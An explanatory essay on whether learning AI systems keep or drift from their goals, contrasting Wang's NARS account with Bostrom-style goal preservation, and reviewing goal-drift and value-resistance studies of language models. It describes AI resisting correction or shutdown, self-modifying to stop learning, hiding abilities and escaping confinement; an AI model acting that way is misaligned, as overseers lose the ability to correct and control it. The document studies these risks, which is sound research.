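*A General Theory of Intelligence* describes how NARS could be built and educated. Its makers would start with the fixed core program and add the operations it needs to sense and act. They could load its memory with initial goals and beliefs "in the spirit of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics", the rules in Isaac Asimov's fiction that forbid robots to harm people. During an education period, the system would receive only chosen materials or deal only with a tutor. Once it was mature enough, they would release it to learn on its own. They could also copy an educated system's memory into a new system, which would then not need the education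 period, although each copy would start to change once it had experiences of its own.

In *NARS in the Future*, the last chapter of his 2006 book *Rigid Flexibility*, Wang expected tutors to influence a system but not completely control it, and he ruled out any "foolproof safety device". He later added that if people could fully control a system's experience, its behaviour would be fully predictable, and it would not be fully intelligent.

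Bieger and colleagues are more optimistic about the early stages. They argue that a new AGI will start out relatively harmless because it will have no experience and only the resources people give it. In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett (2014) had compared such a system to a human baby, which has great potential but soon dies if left alone. Developers could confine the young system, keep it in a virtual world, monitor it and reset it. Critics warn that a superior intelligence would talk its way out or hide its abilities, but *Safe Baby AGI* replies that a baby could do neither. The paper argues that developers should be able to see whether the system is radically improving itself or learning about warfare, and should let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with.

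One reader of the Muehlhauser–Wang dialogue accepted Wang's premise but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader wrote that people are terrible at educating children, even though children have familiar drives and physical limits. If making an AGI is like raising a child with even less certainty about the outcome, the reader argued, it "sounds like a really bad thing to be trying to do". The reader thought Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research, since safety was unattainable, but no reason to keep building AGI. A comment on another online post, *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, similarly argued that there is no scientifically known way to reliably raise a friendly child.

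Another reader of the dialogue replied that people could control an AI's upbringing far more closely than a child's. They could monitor its thoughts directly, raise it in a controlled virtual environment and copy the designs that turned out well. Someone else pointed out that most children grow up to be average people, not supervillains, and was asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. Another argument was that an AI that thought 10,000 times faster than its teachers might act before they could correct it, though its makers could slow it down while it was learning.

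Close monitoring would make the education period safer than a human childhood. It does less to protect against harm after release, when, by Wang's account, the system continues to derive new goals. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a post on LessWrong, warns that if an AI becomes more powerful or more general, "initially benign outputs may be a poor indicator of long-term safety". Wang's premises imply the same, because if experience can change a system's goals, good behaviour during its education is only limited evidence about its later goals. Its makers would have to keep monitoring it, and be able to stop it, for as long as it kept learning.

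### Whether safety research should come first

Muehlhauser and Salamon had recommended speeding up research on AI safety and slowing down research on AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Wang thought these priorities were backwards. He told Muehlhauser that nobody could work out how to educate an AGI without knowing how it worked, and that people would learn most of it "by interacting with baby AGIs". He also thought that nobody yet had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks could do as much damage as risky research.

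Muehlhauser asked whether the argument that more research brings more safety would also justify making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier. A reader objected that scientists already knew a good deal about flu. The reader compared the call for caution to telling the virus research pioneer Dmitri Ivanovsky in 1892 not to study viruses until he knew it was safe.

Muehlhauser's better argument was his list of open problems, most of which could be studied without knowing how to build an AGI. One was to find out what people actually want, which is a matter for philosophy and research on inferring preferences. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* adds a precedent from computer security, where researchers successfully studied covert channels (hidden routes for passing information) decades before anyone saw them used in practice. Wang's argument holds for a theory of education, which depends on how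 the student learns, but it is not a reason to delay work that would be useful for almost any design.

It also doesn't show that capabilities research should continue at full speed in the meantime. Wang wrote in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that cutting off research just because it may go wrong "is not how an intelligent species deals with uncertain situations". People usually deal with a risky technology by trying it carefully and correcting what goes wrong. But Muehlhauser was concerned that AGI might be an existential risk, in which case a bad enough mistake could leave nobody to correct it.

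## Would an advanced system protect its final goals?

In his exchange with Wang, Muehlhauser drew on Bostrom to argue that an advanced system would have reason to preserve its final goals even as its instrumental goals changed. The exchange ended without a reply from Wang to this objection. If Muehlhauser was right, a capable enough system would stop its final goals from changing with experience as Wang describes.

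### Where a goal comes from and what it is for

One reader of the dialogue complained that Wang never separated instrumental goals from ultimate ones, then found Wang's distinction between original and derived goals but thought it was not quite the same idea. The reader was right, because Wang classifies goals by their origin, while Muehlhauser and Bostrom classify them by whether they are pursued for their own sake or as a means to another goal.

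The two distinctions do not always coincide. Someone who asks a robot to find the car keys gives it an original goal, even though that person wants the keys only to drive. A derived goal that remains after its parent goal is gone is no longer a means to any other goal the system has, so in Muehlhauser's terms it has become a final goal.

Muehlhauser agreed that a system will replace one means with a better one for the same end, but Wang's argument depends on the stronger claim that means can become ends. If they do, the system keeps gaining final goals, and the original ones make up a shrinking share of the total. To preserve its original goals, the system would have to guard against new goals that compete with them, as well as against losing them.

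"The goals change" can also describe quite different events. Take a gardening robot whose original goal is to keep a bed of roses alive:

- Someone rewrites the goal, and the robot now looks after a lawn.
- The goal loses influence. It is still in memory, but the robot spends nearly all its time collecting rainwater, which it first did for the sake of the roses.
- The robot forgets the goal, as NARS can when it needs to free memory.
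- The robot pursues the goal by mistaken means, and kills the roses with too much fertiliser.

Wang argues in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that a goal can lose influence, and that a system can forget a goal or pursue it by mistaken means. None of this requires anyone to rewrite the goal. Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to "prevent alterations of its final goals" applies best to rewriting.

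### What it takes to preserve a goal

An agent can act on Bostrom's reason for protecting its final goals only if it represents those goals, foresees a change to them, judges the change by its present goals, and has some way to prevent it. Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources makes some, but not all, of these conditions harder to meet.

NARS can represent its original goals, because it stores them as explicit statements, and a designer could label them as original at little cost.

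A gradual loss of a goal's influence is harder to foresee than a planned rewrite, which a system can learn of from a single sentence. The gardening robot never decides to care less about roses. It fetches water because the tank is low, and every trip is reasonable. A system with little knowledge may not see that its original goal is losing influence, and one with few resources may not check. Still, it does not have to predict each change. It could learn from a few experiences that its goals tend to fade, much as forgetful people learn to write lists.

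NARS already judges its options by the goals it has at the time, so it still meets that condition under Wang's assumption. But those goals include derived ones. If collecting rainwater has become the robot's dominant goal by the time it can protect its goals, it may resist an owner who wants it to go back to the roses, and so preserve a goal that came from earlier drift.

A regular reminder of a few important goals might keep them from fading and would use few of the system's resources. In NARS, however, protecting its goals would itself be a derived goal. The system would have to learn that this protection was useful, and the goal of maintaining it would compete with other goals and could also fade.

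Muehlhauser's reply is therefore a strong argument that an advanced system would keep its final goals from being rewritten, and a weaker argument that it would keep them from fading or being forgotten. The reply doesn't address mistaken means, since the robot that kills its roses with fertiliser still has its original goal.

### When a rational agent keeps its utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument for goal preservation into mathematics. One of them was Hutter, who devised AIXI. In their model of goal change, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent adds up utility over time, giving less weight to later steps:

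*V* = *x*₁ + γ*x*₂ + γ²*x*₃ + …

Here *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the utilities of successive steps, each between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount factor below 1.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in the game's text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. To see what it would do, suppose that γ is 0.9, that the agent expects an average utility of 0.5 per move if it goes on trying to win, and that the average would fall to 0.1 if it stopped caring. These numbers are invented. The choice depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

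| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will behave as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function, and the ignorant agent is indifferent. The realistic agent keeps its function, because it foresees that its later self would play badly. (The 1.4 is 0.5 for the present move plus 0.9 for all the later ones.)

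Everitt and colleagues proved a general theorem for each type. An optimal realistic agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that leave its later actions just as good by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he required the agent to expect a strict improvement before it modified itself. The 2016 theorem drops that requirement.

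The theorem supports Muehlhauser only if the agent has an explicit utility function, can make any modification at any time, and knows what each modification would do. A system with insufficient knowledge would often fail the last condition, which Everitt and colleagues name as an assumption to relax in later work. The theorem also assumes that the utility function changes only when the agent chooses an action that changes it. In NARS, a goal can lose influence or be forgotten without any such choice, as a side effect of how the program manages its memory. The theorem doesn't cover these changes, only deliberate rewriting by the agent itself.

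It also raises a problem for Wang's proposal to educate AI systems. A realistic agent with the wrong utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Even if they meant its utility function to change as it learned, an agent that became good at preserving its goals too early would have a reason to modify itself to stop learning, which would end its education.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper adapted one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't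 press it, she stops painting on the second day because she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replied that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but rejects a necessary means to it.

The critic is right about any agent that cares now about how the wall will look later, as Everitt's realistic agent would. But a designer might build an agent that cares only about satisfying whatever goals it has at each moment. Whether an agent protects its goals therefore depends on what kind of goals they are, and intelligence alone does not guarantee it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, using a different approach, similarly found that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards preserving them but not guaranteed to do so.

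### Later work on changing goals

Herd, Read and colleagues later came close to Wang's position in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), without citing his work on goals. They start from the human brain and describe how people come to value things that predict a reward, such as money, and then pursue those things directly. They call this motivation drift, and it closely resembles goal alienation.

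A designer could prevent motivation drift by fixing a system's goals and making it work out afresh how each action would serve them. Herd and colleagues warn that this worsens another problem, which is that a goal can stay as written while the system's understanding of the words changes. An AI that wants to make people happy might start with conventional methods, then learn more about the world and decide that forcing heroin on them would work better.

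Derived goals that have become independent offer some protection when the original goal is lost. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor. Helping began as a way to follow God's word, and it survives because the person has come to value it in itself. This is a safety argument for letting derived goals persist without the goals they came from, although the same process could equally preserve a harmful goal.

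Herd and colleagues also suggest a compromise for a system with limited resources. It could use quick, learned values to decide what to think about, and fully predict consequences only before it acts, including before it changes its own motivations. Such a system could protect an original goal from deliberate rewriting without tracing every thought back to that goal.

In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist asked why people should expect AGIs to have fixed goals. Bostrom argues that a system with definite final goals has a reason to keep them, but his argument does not show that a system that learns throughout its lifetime will have such goals.

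Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, seeks a middle course through metagoals, which are goals about how a system's other goals may change. One kind is meant to keep the top-level goals stable, and another to let them change gradually. Goertzel doubts that designers could simply make part of the system unchangeable, because its adaptable parts would often get around the restriction. The paper does not list Wang among its references.

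His main mathematical tool for goal stability is the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* be the process that turns the system's present state into its next one, and let *d* measure the distance between two states. If there is a number *c* below 1 such that

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every pair of states, then repeating *F* leads to a single state that *F* leaves unchanged. With *c* = 0.5, two states that start 8 units apart are at most 4 apart after one step, 2 after the next and 1 after the third. Goertzel applies a probabilistic version of this to self-modifying AI, and only sketches the proofs.

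Wang's account gives reason to doubt that an ordinary learning system would meet this condition, since the goals of two copies with different experiences may move further apart. Goertzel wants the system to choose its modifications so that the condition holds on average, though he does not guarantee that it will. To do this, the system must predict how each modification will affect its goals, which is difficult with insufficient knowledge. He also suggests a hybrid, in which the system lets its goals evolve when it can do so safely and keeps them stable when it is too uncertain. If its goals remained badly unsatisfied for a long time, it could accept faster change.

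In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) is more pessimistic about control, arguing that an AGI's "factory settings" for good behaviour could disappear "by dilution or by deliberate choice". By Bostrom's argument, a system has a reason not to discard them deliberately, but dilution can happen without a deliberate choice.

### Goal drift in language models

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models keep to a goal when they act as agents, choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. They put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the session, they told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. They then gave it news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal, without directly instructing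 it to switch.

The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its available budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80 percent to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Scores were much lower when the prompt told the agent to pursue its goal alone and ignore the other.

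Another of their experiments comes closer to Wang's idea that a means can become an end. The agent had to pursue profits for a while as a means of cutting emissions, and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even though the profit phase lasted 64 simulated quarters in some of them. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

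Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the record of the profit phase with filler of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of such messages. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

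In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps of pressure. But many drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through a session and could see its record of bad decisions. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. When the inherited record was long, several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the stocks already held.

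They also had an agent pursue profits for 15 steps, then edited its system prompt so that its goal was to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. Persistence alone is poor evidence that the first two models were protecting their original goal, because they may not have noticed the edit or may have copied their earlier behaviour.

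Two later papers describe problems closer to forgetting and to gradual loss of influence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, identifies the compression of an agent's context as a cause of goal drift. Compression fits a long history into limited space, but it can silently erase information. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that drift is hard to catch because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions", like the gardening robot's trips for water. It proposes training a separate steering agent to detect and correct drift during the work. With such help, an agent might keep its goal even if it cannot foresee its own drift.

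### Resistance to changing goals

Other experiments test whether models resist changes to values they acquired in training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two studies of this and related behaviour, and rated their evidence for self-preservation as consistently positive but weak. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models for resistance to shutdown. Models sometimes acted to preserve themselves, but a harmful action was the only way to protect the goal in these scenarios, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

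Greenblatt and colleagues found some resistance to changes in a model's values, but it fell substantially when they removed explicit information about the coming change. This fits the requirement that an agent foresee a change before it can try to prevent it. It also limits what the result can show about everyday behaviour, when a model might not be told about a coming change. According to the review, neither study tested long-term preventive action, and both relied on artificial crises.

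Neither line of research tests Wang's account of NARS directly. In the drift experiments, the goal came from a prompt, and the agent departed from it within a single session. Arike and colleagues explicitly excluded goals that models acquire in training. A NARS system would store its derived goals in a lasting memory and keep changing them as it learned. An agent that follows its prompt for 64 simulated quarters might therefore still have goals that change over years of learning.

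In the resistance experiments, a model faces an identifiable threat to its learned values. The experiments bear on Muehlhauser's claim that an advanced system would protect its final goals from change, but they do not show whether such a system would notice, or try to stop, a slow change caused by its own learning.
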